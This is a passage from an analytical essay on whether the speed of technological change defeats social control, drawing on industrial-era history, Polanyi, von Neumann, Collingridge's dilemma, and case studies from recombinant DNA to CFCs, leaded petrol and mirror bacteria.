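Other countries had much longer to prepare. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a particular country, for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The average lag was 45 years. They inferred the lags from how each technology's use grew. In their model, growth is steep soon after a technology arrives and then settles down, so the bend in the curve indicates how long ago it arrived. Newer technologies spread faster than old ones, and Comin and Hobijn note in their 2008 draft that this acceleration ran through the whole two centuries, beginning long before computers.

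In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the method to 31 technologies. The average lag was 117 years for mechanical spindles, 75 for rail freight, 51 for telephones, 39 for cars, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks. Across all 31, a technology invented a century later than another took about a third as long to reach the average country.

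The most recent figures exaggerate the trend towards faster spread. The only technologies in the data invented after 1990 are three generations of mobile network, each largely an upgrade of the last. The researchers also counted the people within reach of a signal rather than those using it. A technology invented in 2009 cannot have a lag of 40 years yet, so its average leaves out the slowest countries. Technologies that need more new equipment still spread slowly. Solar cells took 56 years, and electric cars took 37 years from a 1973 prototype.

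Even so, adoption lags have fallen greatly over the long run, and a government that receives a technology within a few years of its invention has few foreign mistakes to learn from. When spinning machinery took a century to reach a country, its government could first see what happened in Lancashire. Prussia restricted child labour in factories in 1839, at a much earlier stage of its industrialisation than Britain had reached when it passed its first effective law.

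### The weavers and the machine breakers

Handloom weavers are the best-known victims of industrialisation, but machines at first made them prosperous. Mechanical spinning supplied plenty of cheap yarn, which increased demand for weavers to turn it into cloth. Crafts cites estimates that their number grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, and that a cotton weaver's weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805 (a pound was then worth 240 pence). By 1830 pay was back to 75 pence, so someone who learned the trade at 15 in 1805 would have seen the going rate fall by almost three-quarters before turning 41. By 1850 power looms had left only 43,000 handloom weavers.

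That is fast compared with a working life, but there was warning. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, and the figures show the number of handloom weavers peaking 35 years later. The early power looms worked badly and spread slowly, which probably made the danger harder to take seriously. People kept entering the trade after its pay had begun to fall.

The weavers recognised the problem and asked for a minimum wage, but they had no means of securing one. The House of Commons refused it in 1808 and again in the 1830s. A royal commission that reported in 1841 offered them little except advice to find other work.

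Other workers turned to force. In 1811 stocking knitters in Nottinghamshire began smashing knitting frames in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd, and by 1812 the movement had spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire. The frames dated from the sixteenth century, and the knitters complained mainly that employers used them to make shoddy goods and cut rates of pay. But the Yorkshire croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand, faced replacement by machines. In 1809 Parliament had repealed an old law that banned one of these machines.

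In March 1812, about a year after the first attacks, Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. The government sent some 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties, and 17 men were hanged at York the following January.

The "Captain Swing" riots of 1830 to 1832 began among farm labourers in southern England, whose winter earnings came largely from threshing corn by hand. Rioters destroyed threshing machines across many counties. The authorities hanged 19 people and transported about 500 to Australia. But farmers in many districts were slow to bring the machines back, so the riots may have delayed mechanisation.

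### Output and wages

Most workers were neither weavers nor threshers. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) compares output per worker with average real wages. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% but real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. The pause in wage growth is named after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, around the time it was ending.

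Allen attributes the pause to the need for capital. New technology made mills and machines more profitable, so a larger share of income went to their owners, whose savings paid for more of both. Wages began to keep pace once enough capital had accumulated. On this account, the workers' long wait was part of how the economy grew and did not require anyone to plan it.

Crafts disputes both the size of the gap and its cause. By his figures, output per worker rose 38% between 1780 and 1840, while the buying power of earnings rose 21%. He argues that two measures of wages have been confused. Workers care about the price of what they buy, such as bread, whereas the division of income between workers and owners depends on the price of what workers make, such as cotton cloth, which was becoming much cheaper. Measured against the price of what the economy produced, wages kept up with output, and workers'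 share of national income was slightly higher in 1840 than in 1780. From 1770 to 1860, the owners of capital gained mainly at the expense of landowners.

*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) attributes the stagnation of wages to population growth, because more people were working a fixed amount of land. According to Crafts, if the earlier relationship between population and wages had held, the extra people alive in 1820 should have cut real wages by about a quarter. Real wages had instead risen by 12% since 1770.

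If that is right, slower industrialisation would have left the average worker worse off. The change that ruined the weavers also fed a growing population, and a government that slowed every industry to protect them would have harmed other people. This weakens any simple claim that the pace was too fast. But welfare depends on more than wages, and these averages leave out the length of the working day, living conditions in the towns and the employment of young children.

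### The Factory Acts

Children worked long hours in the early cotton mills. Some were orphans or paupers whom parishes had sent there as apprentices. Parliament eventually passed a series of laws restricting children's work in the mills.

| Year | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| 1802 | Limited pauper apprentices in cotton and woollen mills to 12 hours a day and phased out their night work |
| 1819 | Banned children under 9 from cotton mills and limited those under 16 to 12 hours a day |
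| 1833 | Banned children under 9 from most textile mills, set limits of 48 hours a week for those under 13 and 69 for those under 18, and created a government inspectorate |
| 1844 | Extended the 12-hour limit to women, put children on half days and required fences around dangerous machinery |
| 1847 | Limited women and those under 18 in textile mills to 10 hours a day, from 1848 |

Until 1833, enforcement of the factory laws depended on local magistrates, who had little time for it and were sometimes friends of the mill owners. The Act of that year appointed four inspectors for about 3,000 mills and gave them the right to enter the mills and question the people inside. Although there were so few inspectors, their reports to the government helped make the case for the later Acts.

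Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771. In 1784 doctors investigating a fever at a mill near Manchester warned that long hours and night work were harming the children there. The first Act followed in 1802 and the inspectors in 1833. It thus took 13 years to notice the harm, 18 more to pass a law against it and another 31 to enforce one seriously, 62 in total. At 3% growth a year, industrial output multiplied by about 2.5 between the first Act and the inspectorate.

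Noticing the problem was the shortest of these stages. The problem was visible, and the elder Robert Peel, who owned the mill that had the fever, later introduced the Act of 1802 himself. Most of the delay came from disagreement over whether the state should interfere and from reluctance to pay for enforcement. Parliament took nearly half a century to provide an inspector for factory children, though it could move quickly when it wanted to and took only about a year to make breaking knitting frames punishable by death.

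### Polanyi on the rate of change

A government may be able to choose how fast a change happens even if it cannot choose whether it happens. The economic historian Karl Polanyi made this argument in the third chapter of *The Great Transformation* (1944), his history of market society. He wrote that "the rate of change is often of no less importance than the direction," and he thought that people could influence the rate far more often.

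His example is the enclosure of farmland under the Tudors. In much of England, villagers had farmed scattered strips in large open fields and grazed their animals on common land. From the late fifteenth century, landlords hedged off fields and commons, and many turned ploughland into sheep pasture. Pasture needed far fewer workers, and some villages emptied. For about 150 years, until the 1640s, the Crown and its ministers tried to prevent this.

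Nineteenth-century historians called the laws against enclosure futile. Enclosure went ahead anyway, and one historian argued that the laws were repeated so often because nobody obeyed them. Polanyi replied that a law which fails to stop a trend may still slow it, and that this may be what people need. He compared the rate of change with the rate at which people could adjust. Suppose enclosure for sheep displaces 100 families a year in a county where the growing cloth trade can employ 120. All the displaced families can find work. If landlords enclose three times as fast, 180 families a year are left without work, although the direction of change and the final landscape are the same.

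The reasoning is sound, but there is little evidence that the Tudors slowed enclosure. Polanyi concedes that their laws do not seem "even to have obstructed it seriously". Landlords filled juries with their own servants, and some avoided a penalty by ploughing a single furrow across a pasture. Polanyi still concludes that England escaped grave damage only because the Crown slowed enclosure, but he does not estimate how much faster it would otherwise have gone.

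The historian J. R. Wordie later estimated that landowners enclosed only about 2% of England in the sixteenth century, but 24% in the seventeenth. The Crown could have produced that pattern by slowing enclosure until it lost its power. Grain prices could also have produced it, because they rose as the population grew and made ploughland worth keeping.

Economic historians have criticised other parts of the book more than this one. Mayhew's largely favourable review, *Markets to Market to Protection*, describes Deirdre McCloskey's objection that markets mattered in much earlier societies than Polanyi allowed. McCloskey's evidence was that Mayan blade makers used obsidian more sparingly the further they were from its source. Mayhew answers that using a scarce material carefully does not show that people lived by selling for profit. The dispute affects the argument about pace because Polanyi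 thought nobody could count on markets to create new jobs for displaced villagers. If Tudor markets worked better than he believed, people could have adjusted faster and needed less protection.

Allen also rejects the common view that the enclosures of the industrial period drove workers off the land. He points out that poor relief paid men to stay in the countryside. Polanyi thought this relief, the Speenhamland system, did great harm by holding back a labour market that was coming anyway. Mayhew notes that some historians dispute his account, but if Polanyi was right, Speenhamland is an example of slowing a change in the wrong way.

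The economist Joseph Stiglitz, in his foreword to Polanyi's book, applies the argument to Russia in the 1990s. The Russian government rushed to create a market economy before the country had the necessary laws and institutions. Output fell by almost half, and the share of people in poverty rose from 2% to nearly 50%. In this case, people clearly chose the rate of change. Poland also reformed very quickly, but its economy was growing again by 1992. The laws and institutions a country already has may matter as much as the speed of its reforms.

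### Whose control was lost

Polanyi agreed with writers who called enclosure a revolution of the rich against the poor. That criticism differs from the claim that enclosure was out of control. Landlords saw an opportunity, chose to take it and got the result they wanted, taking control of the land from villagers.

Mill owners and Parliament decided much of what happened to the weavers and the factory children. The owners chose which machines to install and how long to run them, and Parliament chose which old protections to repeal and which property to defend. Manchester had no member of Parliament of its own before 1832, and most working men in the towns could not vote until 1867.

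Other harms fit the speed argument better, because nobody chose them. Manchester's population roughly quadrupled between 1801 and 1851. Families had reasons to move there and builders had reasons to put up cheap houses, but together they produced a city without adequate drains or clean water. Parliament passed its first national Public Health Act in 1848, 17 years after cholera reached Britain. Nobody chose the warming that greenhouse gases from burning coal would later cause, either. If technology drives itself, as some theories hold, many more harms belong on this list.

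These two kinds of loss call for different remedies. Slower growth would have given Manchester time to build sewers. It would have done less for the factory children, because the people who could have protected them already had time to act but were unwilling. Campaigns, trade unions and a wider right to vote eventually helped the children by changing who had a say.

Pace still mattered to the people who lost out. If the weavers' pay had fallen over sixty years instead of twenty-five, more of them could have finished their working lives at the loom and sent their children into other trades. Mill owners could act as soon as a machine became profitable, whereas workers needed years to organise. Fast change therefore favoured people who already had money and influence. This is a serious reason to worry about fast change, but it does not support the speed argument's claim that events can leave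 nobody in control, because mill owners and Parliament kept a great deal of control throughout.

### Von Neumann's finite earth

Britain relieved some of the strain of industrialisation through overseas trade and the emigration of millions of people. Its mills sold cloth abroad, often ruining weavers in India, and after 1870 cheap American grain made British wages go further. Von Neumann had this kind of expansion in mind when he argued in his 1955 essay that faster technology had mostly extended people's reach because their reaction times stayed fixed.

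The size of the earth limits how far faster transport can extend a government's territory. If a government can manage any territory whose borders its messengers can reach within two weeks, horses that cover 50 kilometres a day let it govern out to 700 kilometres, and trains that cover 500 kilometres a day extend this to 7,000. At about 1,400 kilometres a day, its messengers can reach the opposite side of the globe. More speed then cannot enlarge the territory and can only make events happen sooner.

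Von Neumann first saw this limit in war. By 1940, he argued, even the larger countries of western Europe were too small to survive a major defeat, and only Russia had room to retreat. By 1955 aircraft and nuclear weapons had made Russia too small as well. He expected cheap nuclear energy, automation, better communications and control of the climate to have the same worldwide reach, so that each country's affairs would become every other country's business. A ban on a dangerous technology would have to be worldwide too. He thought any authority strong enough to enforce one could exist only after countries had settled the quarrels that made the ban necessary.

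His specific forecasts did badly. He wrote that energy might be free within a few decades and that people would probably be altering the climate on purpose by then. He did better on the rapid growth of computing, and he mentioned that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world. He warned that most first guesses about the social effects of technology turn out to be wrong.

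The limit was further off than he thought. Exports and imports together grew from about a quarter of world output in 1970 to about three-fifths in 2008, so businesses went on expanding across borders for half a century after he wrote. Countries did not become too small to last, either. The United Nations had 60 members when the essay appeared and has 193 now. Small states have survived largely through alliances, trade and treaties, which partly supports his argument, since he had called for new political forms without saying what they would be.

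His premise about reaction times has held up only where people still take part at each step. Share prices can now crash and recover before anyone notices, because machines trade with one another. The shrinking adoption lags suggest that habits have also proved less fixed than he supposed. But a childhood, a working life and the time between elections are about as long as they were in 1955. A person who learns one trade when young faces the same danger as a weaver did in 1805, and the danger is greater if trades now disappear sooner.

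Von Neumann's hope that humanity would come through again, "after varying amounts of trouble", is hard to reconcile with the rest of his essay. People had come through the earlier tests while they still had room to expand, and he believed they no longer did.

Humanity's record of surviving technological upheaval is also weaker evidence than it looks. Only a species that has survived every upheaval can examine its record, so the record would be perfect even if the odds had been poor each time. And a society can survive changes that ruin many of its members. British wages rose strongly after 1840, but many weavers had already lost their living by then.

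## Fast technologies brought under control, and slow ones that were not

If speed decides whether people can control a technology, they should have controlled slow technologies better than fast ones. Yet biologists learned to splice genes in the early 1970s and had rules for it within a few years, while coal burning is still not under control more than a century after scientists learned that it could warm the planet. This section compares such cases by how fast the technology advanced and whether people managed to redirect it after someone warned of harm.

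### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known account of why timing matters in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that while a technology is new, people can still change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car (recounted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. By the time everybody could see these problems, too much else depended on cars, which Collingridge called entrenchment.

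There may be a period when people know enough about a technology's harms to act and can still do so easily. Rapid change can shorten this period, but how much depends on how the harm comes to light. Suppose a product becomes entrenched once half of all households own it, and causes a disease that first appears 15 years after it goes on sale. If the product takes 25 years to reach half of all households, people have ten years to act. If it takes only ten years, the product is entrenched five years before anyone falls ill.

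Faster spread also brings the warning forward when a harm appears once a certain number of people have used the product, as with a rare side effect. If everything happens two and a half times as fast, the warning comes after six years and entrenchment after ten, which leaves four years to act. Speed is therefore most dangerous when a harm takes a long time to appear however fast the product spreads, as many cancers do.

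Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little cost. He favoured many small units over a few large ones, and several technical options over one. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing and the American space shuttle, none of which is quick to build. On his account, a slow technology can be harder to control than a fast one, because a city can replace a bad model of bus within a few years but may have to keep a bad power station for forty.

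Croy objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend without some idea of how likely and how serious the mistakes will be. Collingridge says people lack this knowledge early on. In 1908 no one could have put a price on monitoring exhaust fumes. Croy also points out that ignorance comes in degrees, since the effects of the electric car were much easier to foresee in 1990 than those of the petrol car were in 1908. He proposes a weaker rule, that at least some of the options under development should be easy to correct. This is more practical because rough foresight is enough to follow it.

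### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that biologists have joined from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. On 28 June Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned to object. He worried that the tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and that laboratories used every day. Berg could not be certain his staff were safe, so he held off putting the combined genes into bacteria, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

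By the summer of 1973 other researchers, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had already put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and the bacteria kept copying it. In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until an international meeting had assessed the risks. Everyone complied, though many protested.

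About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. They agreed, with four or five votes against, to resume most of the recombinant DNA work under safeguards. The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted their statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal money (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). The interim rules arrived about 20 months after the first cloning experiment, and full guidelines followed in July 1976, about three years after the experiment.

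The guidelines matched the strength of the precautions to the estimated risk. The most dangerous experiments required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Some also required weakened bacteria, only about one in 100 million of which would survive outside the laboratory. Congress passed no law to enforce the guidelines. But Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw its money, and that private companies complied voluntarily.

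Haste made the rules stricter than they needed to be. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH when it issued the guidelines, writes that the debate at Asilomar moved too quickly for people to reflect on how unlikely the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to become dangerous. Scientists at another meeting dismissed that danger in 1977, but the restrictions stayed largely in place until the end of 1978. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* records that at an earlier Asilomar meeting, in 1973, the Yale researcher Francis Black had warned that precautions would slow the search for ways to control cancer, and that "it behooves us to accept some risk". Still, making the rules too strict was the kind of mistake Collingridge recommended, because the guidelines allowed for amendment and the NIH could relax them as evidence came in.

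Imperiale and Casadevall think the fears of 1975 were greatly overstated. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that people can redirect a fast-moving technology, but poor evidence that doing so prevented a disaster. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that tests Collingridge's dilemma against several decades of cases, allows for the more worrying reading that the scientists knew very little when they resumed the work and were simply lucky.

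### The ozone layer

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, and his colleagues developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928 to replace the poisonous gases then used in refrigerators. Manufacturers later used them in aerosol sprays and foams. Reported production more than quadrupled between 1960 and 1974. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart. The chlorine this releases destroys ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light.

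People began to respond before anyone had observed damage. Many American shoppers gave up aerosol sprays, and by the end of the decade the United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden had banned most uses of CFCs in them. World CFC production stopped growing for about ten years. At its earlier pace, it would have more than quadrupled again by 1987.

In May 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring, which no one had predicted. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit ozone-destroying chemicals, on 16 September 1987, before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the thinning. This was 28 months after the report and 13 years after the hypothesis that CFCs destroy ozone. The first version required countries only to halve CFC production by the end of the century. In 1990 and 1992 governments tightened it until rich countries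 had to stop production almost entirely by 1996. These steps come close to the "long sequence of small, correct decisions" that von Neumann had asked for.

The atmosphere has responded much more slowly than the manufacturers did. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone-destroying chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen by about a third relative to their levels before the hole. If governments keep to their policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, 79 years after the treaty.

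A single year is weak evidence about this recovery. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest in over two decades. The ozone deficit over Antarctica peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010 (WMO, 2026). But the 2026 hole was close to a record in size, according to Euronews' *How the polar vortex helped close one of the largest-ever ozone holes* (2026). The United Nations' Ozone Secretariat links it to a strong and persistent polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over the continent.

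A better measure of the treaty is what would have happened without it. In a 2009 simulation led by NASA scientists, which assumed that production of these chemicals kept growing by 3% a year, two-thirds of the world's ozone had disappeared by 2065.

### Leaded petrol and greenhouse gases

Midgley had already introduced another harmful product, leaded petrol. In 1921 he found that a lead compound prevents knocking, the uneven burning of fuel that damages engines. Petrol containing the compound went on sale in 1923, although doctors had known for centuries that lead is poisonous. In October 1924 five workers died and dozens fell ill at a New Jersey refinery that made the additive. The manufacturer suspended sales in 1925 while a government committee investigated.

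By Collingridge's reasoning, this was a very good time to act, because the product was two years old, few engines needed it, everyone knew that its main ingredient was toxic, and nobody was selling it. But the committee had only about seven months, too little time to detect damage that builds up over years. It found no good grounds for a ban, though it warned that wider use might bring new dangers and called for more research. The government left most of that research to the industry. Robert Kehoe, a scientist paid by the industry, became the leading authority on lead, and his findings were the basis for a safe exposure limit that turned out to be wrong. Genus and Stirling report that the tendency of a few experts to dominate a field is now known as the "Kehoe" problem.

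By the late 1930s most American petrol contained lead. The US government first ordered reductions in 1973, 49 years after the refinery deaths, and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021. Leaded petrol spread quickly, in about 15 years, but people then had decades in which they could have removed it. A shortage of time can therefore explain the mistake of 1926 but not the delay in correcting it.

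Greenhouse gases built up more gradually. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how much the earth would warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that scientists had confirmed the effect's potential importance two or three decades before governments took it up. Governments signed a general climate treaty in 1992 and agreed the first binding limits, for rich countries only, in 1997. In 2024 the world still emitted over 60% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than in 1990.

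The year 1965, when scientific advisers warned President Johnson about the warming, is a fairer starting point than 1896, because Arrhenius expected it to take many centuries and to do more good than harm. Binding limits came 32 years after that warning, still more than twice the delay for CFCs. The two problems are closely comparable because both involve gases that spread through the whole atmosphere and that no country can deal with alone. Between 1960 and 1974, carbon dioxide emissions less than doubled while CFC production more than quadrupled, yet governments got control of CFCs first.

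### Technologies held back in advance

With two other technologies, people have tried to act before any harm occurs. Most molecules of life exist in only one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Mirror bacteria would be built entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, which work largely by recognising molecular shapes. The bacteria might also have few natural predators, and could then spread without limit. Some of the 38 had been working towards a mirror cell. The group thought that making one was at least a decade away, and asked laboratories not to try and funders not to pay for it unless new evidence showed that it would be safe.

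Scientists discussed the danger at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, but in January 2026 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* noted that countries had not agreed on a plan for it. The restraint is voluntary and has not been seriously tested, because nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium. If biology advances faster than the scientists expected, they will have less than the decade they were counting on, in line with the speed argument.

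Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants inherit. Many countries prohibited it before it was practical, as did a European convention in 1997. CRISPR, a much cheaper and more precise editing tool, arrived in 2012. *Trust in Science* describes scientists responding much as they had to recombinant DNA, with informal discussions, then a published call for a ban on certain uses, and then a large conference. The conference, in December 2015, concluded that it would be irresponsible to go ahead with heritable editing at that stage.

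In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A third child from his experiment was born in 2019. Other scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China tightened its law. By 2020 about 75 countries prohibited the practice and none expressly allowed it. Some American start-ups were still raising money to develop the technique at the end of 2025.

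So one person was able to break a rule that nearly everyone else kept. The damage was limited because an edited gene passes only from parent to child. A mirror bacterium could multiply and spread by itself, so a single breach might be enough to cause widespread damage.

### Comparing the cases

| Technology | How fast it moved | Early warning | First major limits | Delay | Did people redirect it? |
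|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Fast: first paper in 1972, cloning in 1973 | 1971 | 1975, interim US rules | Under 4 years | Yes |
| CFCs | Fast: production more than quadrupled from 1960 to 1974 | 1974 | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 13 years | Yes |
| Leaded petrol | Fast spread, then decades of use | 1924 | 1973, US reductions | 49 years | Yes, but very late |
| Greenhouse gases | Slow: emissions less than doubled from 1960 to 1974 | 1896 or 1965 | 1997, limits for rich countries | 101 or 32 years | Partly |
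| Heritable gene editing | Fast: new tool in 2012, first births in 2018 | Before it was practical | 1997, European convention | None | Mostly, with one known breach |
| Mirror bacteria | Not yet possible | 2024 | None binding | Not applicable | So far |

The speed of these technologies is a poor guide to whether people controlled them. People dealt with two fast-moving technologies within 13 years of a warning, and took far longer over greenhouse gases. However, none of the fast technologies caused harm that grew quickly. Recombinant DNA did no known harm, and CFCs damaged the ozone layer over decades. If the damage had doubled every month, 13 years would have been far too long to wait. The cases are evidence against the claim that rapid change always defeats control, but they do not show what happens when harm grows faster than people can respond.

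### What else differed

Technologies seem easier to control when few actors are involved. At Asilomar, the people who had to agree could fit into a chapel, and most of the Americans among them depended on the same funder. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, whereas almost everyone burns fossil fuels or relies on someone who does. But in the 1920s a single company sold the lead additive for American gasoline, and it used that position to defend its product.

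Visible harm is also an unreliable predictor of control. Satellite maps of the ozone hole alarmed the public, and the deaths at the refinery halted the sale of leaded petrol. Sales resumed because the slower damage, especially to children's brains, was invisible without blood tests and long studies. The biologists at Asilomar acted although no harm was visible.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* proposes that the novelty of the harm matters more than the novelty of the technology. A new factory may release a familiar pollutant, which regulators already know how to limit. Delay is more likely when scientists discover a new way for something to do harm, since they need time to agree and the businesses that depend on it have a reason to dispute the finding. Lead fits this quite well, because the eventual case against leaded petrol concerned doses that experts had thought harmless. CFCs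 and greenhouse gases do not fit, because governments acted fairly soon on CFCs even though the harm was entirely new, and late on global warming even though scientists had long known its basic mechanism. The article attributes most of the later controversy over warming to people with an interest in preventing controls.

A substitute helps most when the people who have to switch gain something by switching. Substitutes made CFCs much easier to control because chemical companies found other gases that worked in refrigerators and that they could sell. (Some of these turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to cut them back too.) Leaded petrol had a substitute from the beginning, since alcohol also prevents knocking, but nobody could patent alcohol for that purpose and profit from it as they could from the lead additive. The American phase-out began only when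 new cars needed unleaded petrol, because lead ruins the catalytic converters that clean their exhaust.

This suggests more generally that control depends on how much the people who could block it would lose. Biologists gave up some experiments for seven months and then carried on under rules. CFC manufacturers lost one product and sold others. Makers of lead additives stood to lose their main business, as do coal and oil companies. People have given up little by not making mirror bacteria, which have no profitable use yet. Countries can also lose military advantage, which is why they find it so hard to give up a weapon that a rival might also build.

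The explanation about losses fits best, but it deserves only moderate confidence, because with six cases and at least five possible causes, one could fit by chance. Speed may also add to the losses, since a technology that spreads quickly soon has customers, employees and investors who would lose from a change, possibly before anyone has measured the harm. Leaded petrol had most of the American market within 15 years, and those who profited from it then resisted change for decades.

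The harm a delay causes depends more on whether it can be reversed than on how long the delay lasts. Average blood lead levels in the United States fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980 as drivers switched to unleaded petrol. The switch did not undo the damage to people who had already grown up with lead, but it protected the children who came after them. CFCs stay in the air for 50 to 100 years, so each year of delay had effects that lasted for generations. A release of mirror bacteria might be irreversible, so a response time of 13 years, which was good for CFCs, could mean a permanent loss of control.

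### Research on restraint

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which people did not pursue a technology they could have expected to gain a lot from, because of concerns about harms that would mostly fall on others. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa draws lessons from three of these cases: geoengineering (cooling the planet, for example by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere), nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

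Korzekwa puts the possible benefits of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and its cost at $1 billion to $10 billion, so the benefits would be at least a hundred times the cost. Yet climate scientists and campaigners have largely prevented even small experiments. He concludes that social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when enforceable regulations back them up, and that scientists have unusual influence while a field is young. The editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on discussing geoengineering, and within two years the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold.

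Restraint can also sustain itself. After about 1970, opposition and regulation led companies to build fewer nuclear power stations. They therefore learned less about building them cheaply and safely, and high costs then discouraged further building. Regulators also have an incentive to refuse approval, because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but seldom for blocking something useful.

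The restraint was not necessarily wise, since people can control a technology and still make a bad choice about it. Korzekwa thinks public support for the current nuclear safety rules is "gravely mistaken", and that vaccine trials of this kind might have saved many thousands of lives during the Covid-19 pandemic. He also questions how strong the temptations were. Society would gain from cleaner air or an earlier vaccine, but no single company could collect most of that value, so the decision-makers may have lost little by giving it up.

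Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, considers a wider range of cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). His examples of restraint include most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began, the 10-gigaton bombs that Edward Teller proposed and nobody built, and an early Soviet version of the internet. He argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the dangerous weapons that exist better than the ones nobody built. Restraint seems to have been easier when a technology took many steps to build and made no money along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Mirror bacteria fit the first condition well.

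Some of Maas's cases are weaker than others. He mentions that American buyers of the early twentieth century came to see petrol cars as more masculine than electric ones, but the poor batteries of the time explain the decline of electric cars at least as well. A government that abandons a project that would never have worked has shown good judgement but not much restraint, and Maas accepts that it is often hard to tell whether people gave something up because it was dangerous, because it cost too much or because officials were quarrelling.

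Neither project can establish how often restraint succeeds, because both look for successes. Maas has about 160 candidates, many of which still need proper study. Nobody knows how many such temptations people have faced, and 160 cases of restraint would be 80% of 200 temptations but only 1% of 16,000. Maas may be right that many cases of restraint left no record, which would raise the percentage by an unknown amount. AI Impacts lists CFCs and the genetic engineering of humans only as plausible cases that it has not investigated.

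The same limit applies to the six technologies in the table, which are all famous because of how they turned out. One clear case of people redirecting a fast technology disproves the claim that this never happens, but six such cases could not show that it usually does. To estimate how often it happens, someone would have to start from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as every technology that scientists publicly warned about in 1975, and trace each one to the present. That list would include recombinant DNA and CFCs, along with others that hardly anyone now remembers.

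## Whether anyone directed technological change in the past

The biologists who met at Asilomar decided how to handle one new technique, but nobody ever met to decide that most people should leave farming, work by the clock or live in cities built around cars. The last step of the speed argument is that the future will probably be bad if people stop choosing it. This matters only if people choose it now and their choices are what keep it good. An AI researcher who replied to the AI Impacts list in *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)* doubts that people do choose it, calling humanity "a weird mess of conflicting incentives, and nobody really controls it". If that is right, fast change cannot take away people's control over the future, because they never had it.

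### Do machines make history?

In the 1950s the French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued that people have little real choice about the methods they adopt. His term *la technique* covers every method that people adopt because it is efficient, from assembly lines to advertising. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, the political scientist Allan Dafoe said that, in Ellul's view, people do make choices, but under coercion. The claim is hard to test because one can call almost any method efficient once people have adopted it over the alternatives.

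The economist Robert Heilbroner made a narrower, testable claim in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He argued that the technology of production develops in one fixed order, so people could not have reached the steam mill without first having the hand mill, or nuclear power without electricity. He pointed out that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, and that nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to get power from the atom in 1700. He also thought scientists could predict roughly what machines would be able to do 25 or even 50 years ahead. Von Neumann's forecast of almost free energy, made twelve years earlier, suggests that Heilbroner was too confident about prediction.

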